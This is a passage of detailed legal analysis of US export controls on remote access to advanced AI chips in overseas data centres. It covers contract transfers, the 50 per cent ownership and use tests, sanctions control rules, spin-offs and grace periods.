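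### The exception for recommender systems

The new control does not apply when the compute serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos on a social network or suggests products in an online shop. The system's only purpose must be to rank, filter or suggest things. The company relying on the exception must report to BIS the name of the D:5 company, the aggregate TPP and the checks it carried out.

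ByteDance could use the exception for chips that only choose which TikTok videos to show, but would lose it if it also trained a chatbot on those chips overnight. The definition excludes any system that generates new text, images, audio, video or software, or that incorporates a model that does. An online shop that uses a language model to read product reviews before ranking the products might not qualify, even if its customers never see the model's output.

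Katten identifies an apparent conflict in the rule. Under the preamble, data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the exception has no such limit. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

The exception depends on how the compute is used, so it does not transfer automatically with a contract. If a Chinese retailer assigns ten racks to a Chinese AI laboratory, the operator needs a licence before the laboratory takes over, and the report naming the retailer does not protect the operator.

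### When a contract transfer becomes an export control transfer

A compute contract can change hands without any chips moving, and the EAR's definition of a transfer (in-country) left it unclear whether a new remote customer counted as a change of end use or end user. According to WilmerHale, BIS now considers a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" to be a transfer (in-country). Under the rule's preamble, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must then obtain a licence.

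The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they took no part in the original export. A Malaysian operator that bought used servers from another Malaysian company is as responsible as one that imported them. Suppliers that ship covered items without a licence must now warn the recipient of the requirement in writing and keep a record of the warning.

In the earlier example, B, the Singapore customer, has a five-year reservation of 1,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, with an aggregate TPP of 36 million. If B novates the contract to a subsidiary of a Chinese group, the operator signs the novation and knows who the new customer is, and it needs a licence before it gives the subsidiary access. If B assigns the contract without telling the operator, the end use changes in the same way, but the operator may not know until the new customer asks for an account.

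A resale has the same result, because the rule covers indirect access. A takeover of B by a Chinese group is harder to spot. The preamble's test is whether the data centre "starts providing" compute to D:5 companies, so it seems to cover a takeover even though no contract has changed. Whether the operator has broken the rule depends on when it knew, or became aware of a high probability, that B had a new parent.

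A transfer can need a licence even when the recipient is already a customer. For example, a Chinese company with four GB200 racks might take over a fifth from a Japanese company, bringing its access to 13.0 million TPP. The operator should assume that the licence has to cover all five racks, because the rule applies to the company's total access. A transfer from a Chinese company to a Japanese one does not need a licence under section 744.24, as long as the Japanese company is not acting for a D:5 company.

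The rule also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use or quantity. Recipients in these five countries are exempt if they are headquartered in the United States, or have an ultimate parent there, and the supplier reports the transaction to BIS. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

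This could make the novation in Malaysia a problem even if the new customer is an ordinary Japanese company. If a company that rents a chip is its "end user", every change of customer in Malaysia might count as a transfer within the country. That would be a very heavy burden on cloud companies, and BIS probably didn't intend it, since its explanation of changes in use concerns changes to a prohibited use. The better reading is that the extra licence applies when the servers themselves pass to another company in Malaysia, though a sentence of guidance could settle the point.

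### Can the company that gives up the contract be liable?

The operator has the chips, so its position is fairly clear. It is less clear whether B is liable when it passes on a reservation for chips it has never owned or held. The analysis below is based on the rule's wording.

There is a good argument that B is not making a transfer under the export controls. Steptoe describes the control as applying to any person in possession of the item, and B has only a contract right. In an assignment, B gives A a claim against the operator, but A cannot use the chips until the operator provides access. A novation makes B's position stronger, because the operator agrees to the new customer and can check it.

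The case against B starts with the phrase "other party making the transfer", which would be redundant if only owners and operators could make a transfer. A transfer is also defined by a change of end use or end user, which someone can cause without touching the chip. If B has exclusive use of 14 racks and gives the passwords to a Chinese company, B alone has changed the end use, and the operator may not know.

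WilmerHale describes liability slightly more broadly than Steptoe, extending it to anyone "in possession of, or responsible for" the hardware, and B could be responsible for a dedicated cluster that it controls remotely. On balance, B has the greatest exposure when it keeps the contract and itself hands over access, and the least when the operator approves a novation based on accurate information. B's exposure in an ordinary assignment falls between the two and depends on how much control it had over the machines.

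B could also be liable for its part in someone else's violation, because section 764.2 of the EAR prohibits causing or aiding one. If the operator knew that A was a D:5 company and gave it access without a licence, B might be liable for arranging the assignment. But if B deceived the operator, so that it did not know this, the operator may not have violated section 744.24, and an investigator might have to show that B itself made the transfer. BIS could remove this uncertainty by stating that a customer who causes a prohibited change of use is a party making the transfer.

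Until then, B should get written confirmation of who the new customer's ultimate parent is and tell the operator before any access changes. If the new customer is a D:5 company above the threshold, B should not proceed until it has seen the licence.

### The older control and the 50 per cent test

Section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR restricts the supply of advanced chips "for an entity" that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS introduced this wording in October 2023 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. Companies commonly read it as covering chips that a Chinese company would receive, for instance at its own data centre in Singapore.

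BIS now says that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" that situation. According to the new preamble, the control also applies if a D:5 company bought the chips directly or indirectly, or is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre's computing capacity. BIS defines primary use as more than 50% of total compute, and tells companies that violated the control under this reading to disclose the violation.

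The older control has no minimum amount of compute, so a Chinese start-up that uses most of a very small data centre could fall within it. These examples use GB200 racks and assume that each customer is a D:5 company and that the operator and supplier know this.

| Racks the customer uses | Aggregate TPP | Share of the data centre | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 | 10.4 million | 4% | Neither |
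| 4 of 7 | 10.4 million | 57% | Older control, as BIS now reads it |
| 5 of 100 | 13.0 million | 5% | New control |
| 5 of 8 | 13.0 million | 63% | Both |
| 3 of 50 and 2 of 50 at linked sites | 13.0 million | 6% and 4% | New control |
| 3 of 50 and 2 of 50 at separate sites | 7.8 million and 5.2 million | 6% and 4% | Neither |

The percentage can change without any action by the Chinese customer. If the operator of the seven-rack data centre adds one rack for someone else, the customer uses exactly half and no longer exceeds the limit. If another tenant leaves and takes its two racks, a customer with four racks out of nine would go from 44% to 57%. An operator therefore has to recalculate when any tenant arrives or leaves, not only when a D:5 company signs a contract.

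It is also unclear what the 50% is a share of. A data centre might be one building, a campus or several linked sites, and a customer could easily be the main user of the building but not of the campus. Steptoe's summary is stricter, since it refers to a D:5 company that is the exclusive or primary user "of the item". On that reading, four racks reserved for a Chinese customer would count as 100% even in a 100-rack data centre. Steptoe warns that BIS's statement may raise questions about "bare-metal" rentals, in which a customer gets whole physical servers. The table measures the share of the data centre's capacity because the preamble's example does, but BIS gives that as an example, not as the limit of the control.

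The part about purchasers could matter more than the percentage in some cases. If Megaspeed used the deposit from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to buy chips, BIS might regard Apex as an indirect purchaser even if Alibaba never logged in to them. An ordinary deposit on a rental is weaker evidence of an indirect purchase, because the provider would be buying the chips for its own business.

The recommender exception probably does not apply to the older control, because it is part of section 744.24. A Chinese shopping company that uses 60% of a data centre for product recommendations might therefore be exempt from the new control and still need a licence under the old one.

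Which control applies may affect an application's chances. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, and the usual exceptions that let exporters ship without a licence do not apply. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with D:5 headquarters or parents, including those outside D:5 countries. If BIS applies that policy to remote customers under the older control, a company asking to use four racks out of seven could face a harder review than one asking for 50 racks in a much larger data centre, which would be strange for a rule concerned with the amount of computing power.

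### Does BIS have the authority?

For 17 years, BIS's published opinion was that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. Congress then considered giving BIS clear power over such services. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend US export control law to foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies such as AI chips. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

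WilmerHale argues that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new legislation, and has now issued much the same restriction without that legislation. The firm questions whether current law lets BIS regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. Jones Day also sees a change in the type of licensing, from licences based on items to licences based on services provided through them.

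BIS calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". It says the licence is still for the export, reexport or transfer of a chip, and that remote use matters because it is the chip's end use. This has some precedent, since in 2009 exporters could ship certain computers without a licence only if nationals of five countries could not use them remotely. BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked the power, because an agency may ask Congress for explicit authority simply to avoid a lawsuit.

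BIS has its strongest case when an American supplier ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, because the chips are actually exported and BIS often restricts exports by end use. Its case is weaker when a foreign operator gives a new customer access to chips that arrived years ago. The definition of a transfer supports BIS there, but in its 2009 opinion, BIS described the same activity as a service that sends nothing to the user.

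BIS's reading of the 2023 control is the most vulnerable. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access to restricted countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that Chinese companies were able to rent capacity abroad, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". BIS took three years to say that the 2023 wording covers a data centre's main remote user, which is hard to explain if it always did. In BIS's favour, "for" is a broad word that quite naturally covers a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant.

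Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the rule, and Treasury helped write it, according to BIS's press release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

Ignoring the rule is still risky. A company that relied on the argument about authority would probably have to make it while defending itself in an enforcement case, and its chip suppliers might stop deliveries long before a court decided. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so companies can ask it to change the threshold or explain how to count linked sites.

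### Data centres in Europe and Japan

The US rule also applies to covered chips in European and Japanese data centres, whether or not local law has an equivalent. Datasection reportedly negotiated a right to cancel Tencent's rental near Osaka if the United States changed its rules on China, which suggests that American law was the main constraint there even before November. Katten notes that European projects can still obtain and run US hardware for ordinary customers, but a large cluster for a Chinese-controlled affiliate could require a licence in an allied country too.

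A British or Japanese operator should therefore test a proposed transfer against the US rule and take separate advice on its own country's export law, because approval from one government would not replace a licence from the other.

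## Testing ownership, sanctions and spin-offs

Whether a transfer of compute needs a government licence often depends on who owns the new customer. A company with a Singapore office may be a barred party even if it is on no government list. For advanced chips, the legal test is where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. For US sanctions, it is whether blocked persons own at least half of the company. BIS has suspended a similar test for the Entity List. British and EU authorities also consider who controls the company, regardless of shareholdings.

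### Headquarters

The headquarters test applies to a company anywhere in the world. BIS confirmed this for chip sales in guidance of 31 May 2026, a year after it promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that the promise never covered the restriction on D:5 companies because that restriction was older than the rule. A law firm's article on Mondaq advises companies that took the promise as a broader relaxation to re-examine their recent sales.

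ByteDance was not on the Entity List in early 2026, so a search of that list would not have flagged the rental in Norway by its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. But Spring is still a D:5 company because its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing.

Joint ventures are harder to classify because BIS's summary of the remote access rule gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. If a Chinese group and a Japanese group each own half of a neocloud in Osaka, a compliance officer could reasonably argue that it has two ultimate parents or none. Until BIS clarifies this, it is safer to treat the neocloud as a D:5 company.

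Individual owners create a similar gap, because a person has no headquarters. If a Beijing entrepreneur personally owns a Singapore company, that company may have no parent company. Jones Day reads the rule as covering companies that individuals in China own or control, which would include this one. BIS refers only to headquarters when it describes which customers trigger the licence requirement, but it tells data centres to check for ownership or control by any "persons" in D:5 countries. Under BIS's wording, the entrepreneur's ownership may not trigger a licence requirement, but it is a good reason to ask whom the company is working for.

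A company with no Chinese parent would also seem to stop being a D:5 company if its directors and senior staff moved from Beijing to Singapore. Changing the address on its letterhead would not be enough. To tell whether a company has really moved, an investigator can check where the directors meet, where the chief executive works and who approves large contracts.

### Owning half the shares

OFAC has applied its 50 per cent rule for many years, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. Under the rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly, even if OFAC has never named it.

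Suppose two blocked businessmen own 30% and 25% of a neocloud, and a pension fund owns the other 45%. The two men's stakes add up to 55%, so the neocloud is blocked even if they have never met, and an American company may not rent chips from it without OFAC's permission. If the second man sells six percentage points to an unconnected buyer, the total falls to 49% and the rule no longer applies.

An investigator has to test indirect stakes by starting at the top of the ownership chain and checking each company in turn, rather than by multiplying percentages. If a blocked person owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of a neocloud, the holding company is blocked, so its entire stake counts and the neocloud is blocked too, even though the person's economic share is only 25%. If the blocked person instead owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the neocloud, neither company is blocked,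 even though the person's economic share is 49%.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiary as legally distinct, so suppliers could serve it unless BIS had listed it too, although BIS warned that dealing with a related company might be a red flag. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* (2025) describes the result as "whack-a-mole", in which listed companies could keep creating affiliates and BIS had to list them one by one.

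BIS changed its approach in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed parties (Federal Register, 2025). National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that BIS modelled the test on OFAC's and that stakes are added together, so two listed parties holding 30% and 20% meet the threshold. The rule also counts owners on the Military End-User List and some parties that OFAC has sanctioned. It applies only to foreign companies, so it does not cover an American company even if a listed party owns half or more of it.

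When several listed parties own a company, the strictest restriction on any of them applies. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) notes that this is true even if it falls on the smallest shareholder. If one listed party owned 30% and another 25%, a supplier would have to check the licence requirements for both and apply the stricter set.

The rule would catch Latamfiberhome, an Ecuadorian cable company whose English website does not mention foreign ownership. Sayari's *BIS50 Report* (2025) found in Ecuadorian corporate records that the Chinese company Fiberhome, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2020, owns 51% and an Ecuadorian company owns the rest. Sayari sells ownership data for such checks, so it benefits from making them look necessary, but anyone can verify this finding in the public register. Fiberhome could escape the test by selling 2% of the shares, which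 would reduce its stake to 49%.

The rule would not have affected Aivres, which made the servers INF Tech rented. Inspur's one-third stake in Aivres's parent is too small on its own to trigger the rule, and Aivres is an American company in any case.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. The rule is unchanged and will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. The timing of its return may therefore depend more on trade negotiations than on what BIS learns about affiliates.

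For now, suppliers and investigators cannot assume that a listing extends to subsidiaries. The Commerce Department listed both Megaspeed and its subsidiary Speedmatrix, for instance, and listing Megaspeed alone would not have automatically restricted supplies to Speedmatrix. Ownership tests also extend restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. Listing Apex did not restrict its owner, Alibaba, and would not do so under the Affiliates Rule either.

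The suspension also removed the red flags that BIS had added to its guidance. One of them applied when an exporter knew that a listed party owned part of a customer but did not know how much. The exporter had to find out or apply for a licence. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer licence applications. That is a small number for a rule covering so many companies, probably because BIS expected most suppliers to turn such customers away.

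Contracts that run past January need particular care. A server maker that agrees in December 2026 to make monthly deliveries to a company like Latamfiberhome may need no licence for the first delivery but need one for the rest. The server maker should check the customer's ownership now, and the contract should let it stop deliveries if the rule returns.

### Control

Someone can control a company while owning very little of it, through a right to appoint directors, an agreement with other shareholders or a large loan. Neither OFAC's rule nor the Affiliates Rule restricts a company because of control alone. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates* (2025) notes that under the Affiliates Rule, BIS regarded a significant minority stake, shared board members or other signs of control as reasons for further checks.

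EU and UK sanctions go further because control can be enough on its own. EU guidance on asset freezes lists signs of control, such as the power to appoint most of a company's managers or to use its assets. If a listed person controls a company, the starting assumption is that money paid to the company also benefits that person. The UK's Russia regulations have a more open-ended test. A person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, by any means, get it to follow their wishes in most cases or in significant respects.

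The EU and UK also count shares differently. EU guidance sets the threshold at 50% and adds listed persons' stakes together. The UK threshold is more than 50%, and UK officials do not normally combine separate stakes unless the owners have a joint arrangement or one controls the other's rights.

| Who owns the company | US 50 per cent rule | EU asset freeze | UK asset freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sanctioned persons, with 30% and 25% | Blocked | Counts as owned | Not on shares alone, unless they act together |
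| One sanctioned person with exactly 50% | Blocked | Counts as owned | Not on shares alone |
| One with 40% and the right to appoint most directors | Not automatically blocked | Counts as controlled | Counts as controlled |
| One with 10% who can usually get their way | Not automatically blocked | Depends on the evidence | Probably counts as controlled |

An ownership test is easy to apply but also easy to avoid, since a sanctioned person whose stake drops from 50% to 49% may keep all their influence. A control test covers that person, but a provider can rarely be sure of the answer. In 2023 England's Court of Appeal remarked, in *Mints v National Bank Trust*, that the UK wording might make President Putin the controller of every company in Russia. A month later the High Court read the wording more narrowly and looked for influence that already existed. Neither reading is practical for a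 data centre that has to check hundreds of customers quickly, but it is reasonable to ask who appoints the directors of a customer that wants thousands of chips.

The remote access rule combines the two approaches. The licence requirement depends on headquarters, but a supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on direct or indirect "ownership or control". The data centre therefore has to investigate control even where control does not decide whether a licence is required. A 20% Chinese shareholder with a veto over large contracts does not obviously make a Singapore company a D:5 company, but a data centre would find it hard to claim it had no reason to ask further questions.

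### Contract rights as blocked property

When OFAC blocks a company, it freezes the company's contract rights along with its money, because sanctions definitions of property include contracts and services of any nature. Blocked property includes chip reservations, the unused part of prepaid deposits and refund claims against the provider. Americans may not transfer or otherwise deal in blocked property without OFAC's permission.

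Suppose OFAC blocks a company that holds a three-year reservation with an American cloud provider, and the company sells the reservation to a German manufacturer. The manufacturer is harmless, and the transfer would raise no concern under the chip controls. But the provider would violate sanctions by putting the contract in the manufacturer's name, because it would be helping a blocked company turn its property into cash. The provider could not simply refund the deposit either. Under US sanctions regulations, the transfer would have no legal effect, even if it would otherwise be valid under New York contract law.

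Sanctions can apply even when the blocked person's name appears nowhere. If a blocked businessman pays for a compute reservation in his cousin's name and collects the income from renting it out, he has an interest in the contract, so it is blocked property even if the cousin's company passes the 50 per cent test. An intermediary subject to US jurisdiction that transfers the contract on the businessman's behalf therefore commits its own violation.

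BIS does not freeze the property of companies on the Entity List, so they can generally still sell a contract right or recover a deposit, unless the deal involves a transfer of controlled items that needs a licence. A compliance officer therefore has to check which list a company is on before deciding whether to stop a payment or only a delivery.

### Real and sham sales

Owners who want to pass a 50% test can sell shares, so officials have to decide whether a sale is real. When a blocked owner has sold its stake in a business, OFAC advises companies dealing with that business to check that the sale actually happened and was not a sham. The share register shows the new owner on paper, but an investigator also needs to know who paid, who now makes the decisions and who receives the profits.

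A test of whether a stake has really been sold can start with the price. If a neocloud is worth $500 million, a 6% stake should cost about $30 million. A buyer with no other business and very little capital must have got that money from someone else, and if the seller lent it, the seller may still bear all the risk of owning the shares. The sale is also suspect if the seller has an option to buy the stake back for the same price, or an agreement to keep voting the shares or collecting the dividends.

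Some connections are visible in public records. Kharon, which sells screening data, examined Beijing E-Science, a laboratory equipment maker on the Entity List. E-Science's chairman, Kong, owns 80% of its direct parent, Beijing Hileed Solutions, which the US Treasury designated in 2006 for supporting Iran's missile programme. Seven days after BIS listed E-Science, Kong founded Microblox Technology, which Kong owns outright. Microblox seems to do similar work and has the same Beijing address.

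The Affiliates Rule would not necessarily cover Microblox, because it belongs to Kong personally, not to E-Science or Hileed. The rule counts only the stakes of listed owners, so a restriction on one company does not extend to another just because they share an owner. A supplier would also have to establish whether Kong was a listed party. The address and the timing are much better evidence here than the ownership percentages. They do not prove that Microblox bought anything for E-Science, but they give a supplier good reason to refuse an order until it knows who will use the goods.

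Trading records can add to this evidence. Kharon found that Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary, bought advanced components from Western companies and sold products to China's defence sector before the United States listed it. In 2021 it supplied a laser diode to an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops nuclear weapons and had been on the Entity List since 2020. A check of Haucore's ownership alone would have missed these defence sales, which were the most serious problem.

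But many companies set up subsidiaries for ordinary reasons. Kharon also flagged a new unit of the AI developer Zhipu with paid-in capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million). The unit is licensed to develop AI software, and Kharon considers this overlap with its parent's business and the timing of the launch a potential risk of diversion. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Microblox, because an AI company's subsidiary would normally work on AI.

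With compute, an investigator can also check what the chips are used for after a sale. If a Chinese developer sells its Singapore unit but the unit's chips go on training the developer's models, who owns the unit hardly matters. The remote access rule covers compute supplied "for" a D:5 company, so the unit's rental could need a licence even if the sale was genuine.

### Spin-offs

In a spin-off, a parent company gives its shareholders the shares in one of its businesses. If a Beijing company spun off its Singapore cloud unit, the unit would no longer have a Chinese parent, but the same people would own both companies. With its headquarters in Singapore and no listed owners, the unit could pass the headquarters test and the 50 per cent test at once. Probably only an enquiry into who controls the unit would show that little had changed.

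According to National Law Review, BIS explains in the preamble that data centres must check customers' ownership and control so that companies do not avoid the remote access rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". This gives the reason for the checks but no guidance on how a data centre should treat a company that really has separated. A former subsidiary with new owners, new managers and its own customers should eventually count as independent. If it still shares a founder and its largest customer with its old parent, the data centre should assume it is not independent until it sees evidence that it is.

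Megaspeed's split from its Chinese parent, 7Road, is the best-documented separation in this field. It took place in 2023, according to ServerNews. The reports that trace Megaspeed's ownership to the little-known Swiftdata do not include the price Swiftdata paid. Megaspeed's supplies of Nvidia hardware continued uninterrupted after the split.

A supplier running the three tests on Megaspeed before its November 2026 listing would have learned little from any of them. Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore, but its ultimate parent was unclear. Its known owner was not a well-known Chinese company, and public records did not show who controlled it. Listing Megaspeed by name avoided the need to prove who owned it, but most of the known imports had already taken place.

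DayOne, the Singapore data centre operator, separated from a Chinese company much more openly. Hindustan Times reports that it was once an international affiliate of the Chinese operator GDS Holdings and was called GDS International until 2025. It has since brought in investors including SoftBank's Vision Fund, Coatue Management and Ken Griffin, and it raised $4.5 billion in June 2026. Banks and large investors examined the company before investing, so there is far more evidence that its new shareholders are real than there is for Swiftdata's.

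New investment can change the result of an ownership test even if the parent sells no shares. If a Chinese parent owns 60% of a company and the company issues new shares equal to 30% of the enlarged total, the parent's stake falls to 42%, which is too small to meet the 50 per cent test. The parent may still be the largest shareholder and choose the chief executive. A data centre should ask for the shareholders' agreement as well as the percentages, because the agreement normally lists the appointments and decisions that the parent still controls.

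### Government licences after a sale or split

A separated business may need a government licence that its former parent holds. The parent can ask BIS to approve a transfer, but the new holder must be subject to US jurisdiction. A Malaysian neocloud that buys a licensed American company's data centre business may not meet that condition, and would then need to apply for its own licence.

If the neocloud buys the data centre and its contracts, the licence stays with the seller. If it buys the whole American company, the same legal company still holds the licence, so there may be nothing to transfer. But BIS granted the licence on the basis of facts about the company, and a Chinese buyer would change the most important one. The purchase could also turn the licence holder into a D:5 company. The American company should ask BIS before relying on the licence again, and the sale contract should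 make completion conditional on the answer.

BIS allows each licence to be transferred only once, which is awkward for businesses that change hands often. If a cloud company transfers its licence to a spin-off in 2027 and the spin-off sells the same business in 2028, the buyer has to apply for a new licence. BIS can then review the customers again, which is useful if the sale was meant to distance the licence from the company BIS originally approved.

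### Known violations and evasion

Selling a business does not erase an earlier violation. One of the EAR's general prohibitions bars anyone from selling, transferring, financing, storing, using or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If a neocloud obtained its chips through an unlicensed sale, a buyer that learns this during due diligence cannot simply take over the machines, and may need BIS's permission even to keep running them.

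When BIS restated the headquarters test in May 2026, some operators might have learned that their chips had needed a licence, which could have shut down many data centres. BIS therefore allowed genuine data centre operators that otherwise complied with the EAR to continue using, storing, disposing of and servicing their chips until further notice. Crowell & Moring describes the concession as limited to ongoing activity, so it may not cover a purchase of the same chips. Contracts that predate a restriction, including transfers made just before a listing, raise further difficulties.

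The EAR also prohibit acting with intent to evade them. A Chinese group that sells its Singapore unit to an independent buyer and stops using the unit's chips has probably not evaded anything, even if the rule was its only reason for selling. The restriction no longer applies because the unit's owner and the chips' users have changed. If the group sells the unit to an employee, lends the employee the money to buy it and keeps the log-ins, investigators could use the sale as evidence of intent. Messages about why the group chose that buyer, and drafts of any side agreement, would be more useful to them than the final ownership chart.

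## Judging transfers made before a restriction

Companies usually have warning of a restriction on a technology, through legislative debate, officials' comments to reporters or advice from their lawyers. Before it takes effect, they can reserve chips, take over someone else's contract or buy the company that holds it. Officials then have to decide what to do about rights that changed hands while the transfer was still lawful.

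Companies had long warning of the remote access rule. The House of Representatives passed a bill on the same subject in January 2026, ten months before BIS released the rule on 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving D:5 companies above the threshold have 90 days from that date to get a licence.

### Reserving capacity before the rule

In the week before the release, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected tighter restrictions, according to a Reuters report citing three people familiar with the matter (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, The Business Times). They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the House bill pass the Senate. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to lock in overseas capacity, and other companies had asked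 data centre operators about reservations.

This shows that companies wanted to move early, but it does not show that many of them succeeded. The report does not identify the cloud provider or mention any signed contracts. Rented capacity in Malaysia and Indonesia did grow quickly in 2026, but Chinese companies were short of advanced chips and would probably have rented more anyway. To show that a particular company was trying to act before the rule took effect, an investigator would need to know when its talks began. It would also help to know whether the company asked for more chips or an earlier start after hearing about the planned rule.

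Two of Reuters' sources said that traders in China's grey market had begun stockpiling restricted processors because they feared a wider crackdown on smuggling. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans, so it could keep training in China while Alibaba and ByteDance turned to South-East Asia.

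Chips in a company's own building keep working after the law changes, but a reservation is only a promise of future service. Suppose a Chinese company signed a five-year reservation on 10 November 2026 and started using the chips that day. If BIS refused a licence, the company would get 99 of its 1,826 days of service before the grace period ended on 17 February 2027. If it had paid 15% upfront, that would have covered 274 days, and its contract would determine whether it could recover the payment for the 175 days it didn't receive.

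Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute "no matter when you actually started leasing or building capacities outside of China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

### Restricting use instead of the transfer

A government can restrict what the new holder does after a transfer, regardless of when the transfer happened. Officials then don't have to find out when the company acquired its right or what it intended. Companies gain little by making transfers early, and nobody is penalised for something that was lawful when they did it. BIS took this approach when it applied the licence requirement to changes of use at existing data centres.

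The cost falls on companies that relied on the old law. An operator may have borrowed money to buy chips for a Chinese tenant with a five-year contract, and it still has to repay the loan after the tenant leaves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protections they now need, and advises them to work out who is responsible for getting a licence.

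Applying the rule to existing arrangements is also legally difficult. BIS can call the arrival of a new Chinese customer a transfer (in-country), but it is hard to identify a transfer when a customer keeps using the chips it has used since 2024. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition a licence for an existing arrangement would lift.

That may explain the unusual penalty. BIS wrote that existing providers must get a licence within 90 days "or face future export restrictions". BIS can carry out this threat without proving that continued service is a violation, for example by notifying chip suppliers that they need a licence to ship to that data centre. Such a notice would put strong pressure on an operator that buys new chips every year, but much less on one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

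### Grace periods

Operators need some time to comply. Before November, many did not have to know who owned their customers, and cutting off a customer by mistake could be expensive. Katten advises them to count the 90 days from publication, not from the announcement, which moves the deadline from 14 to 17 February.

Ninety days may still be too short for some of them, because they must obtain a licence by the deadline, not just apply for one. BIS's regulations allow it up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, so an operator that spent December tracing its customers' parents could still be waiting on 17 February. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not said what factors it will consider, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, so the operator can't easily predict the decision.

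In 90 days, though, a Chinese customer with a large training run ready to start could do much of the work. A company with 10,000 B200 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers in that period at full speed, or 7 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40%. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold is 10^26 operations. BIS could reduce this advantage in future rules by requiring operators to report existing customers in the first few weeks and barring those customers from adding chips in the meantime.

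Some companies are also using the time before the deadline to see how strict BIS will be. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips but have not decided how much, because they don't know how aggressively Washington will enforce the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. A deadline puts little pressure on customers who expect BIS not to enforce it.

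Shipments have a separate and much narrower allowance. Chips already in transit on 19 November may complete the journey under the old rules if they arrive by 19 December. Morrison Foerster describes this allowance as conditional. It does not cover an exporter that had signed a contract but not yet shipped the servers. BIS included a similar clause when it corrected its chip controls in 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule*.

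The date of a shipment is also easier to check than the date of a contract. The carrier has no stake in the sale and records when it collects the goods, whereas two companies that want to qualify for a grace period can backdate the assignment of a contract. An investigator should therefore check when the new customer first logged in and first paid.

BIS was right not to go further and exempt old contracts until they expire. Tan expects Chinese customers to hold much of South-East Asia's capacity for five to seven years, so an exemption would have delayed much of the rule's effect into the 2030s. It would also have made old contracts more valuable, and Chinese companies could have bought the firms that held them.

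### BIS's new reading of the 2023 control

BIS also claims that some earlier arrangements were never lawful, because it now reads its October 2023 control as covering data centres where a D:5 company bought the chips or was the main user. On that reading, a data centre that gave 60% of its capacity to a Chinese company in 2024 may have been part of a violation for more than two years. BIS wants companies in this position to file voluntary self-disclosures.

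The claim appeals to BIS because it lets the agency pursue arrangements that began before the new rule, especially large clusters built for one Chinese customer, without voiding any contract or asking Congress for new powers. It also gives BIS more leverage when an operator applies for a licence to continue.

Lawyers object that BIS gave no clear warning. According to National Law Review (2026), the 2023 rule did not expressly say that supplying chips "for" a Chinese company included delivering their computing power as a service. The article mocks BIS's position as retroactive. In 2024, Akin Gump still treated controls on rented computing as something BIS might add later. Latham & Watkins wrote in 2026 that many people saw a gap in BIS's powers over remote access, and that this perception had helped the House bill pass.

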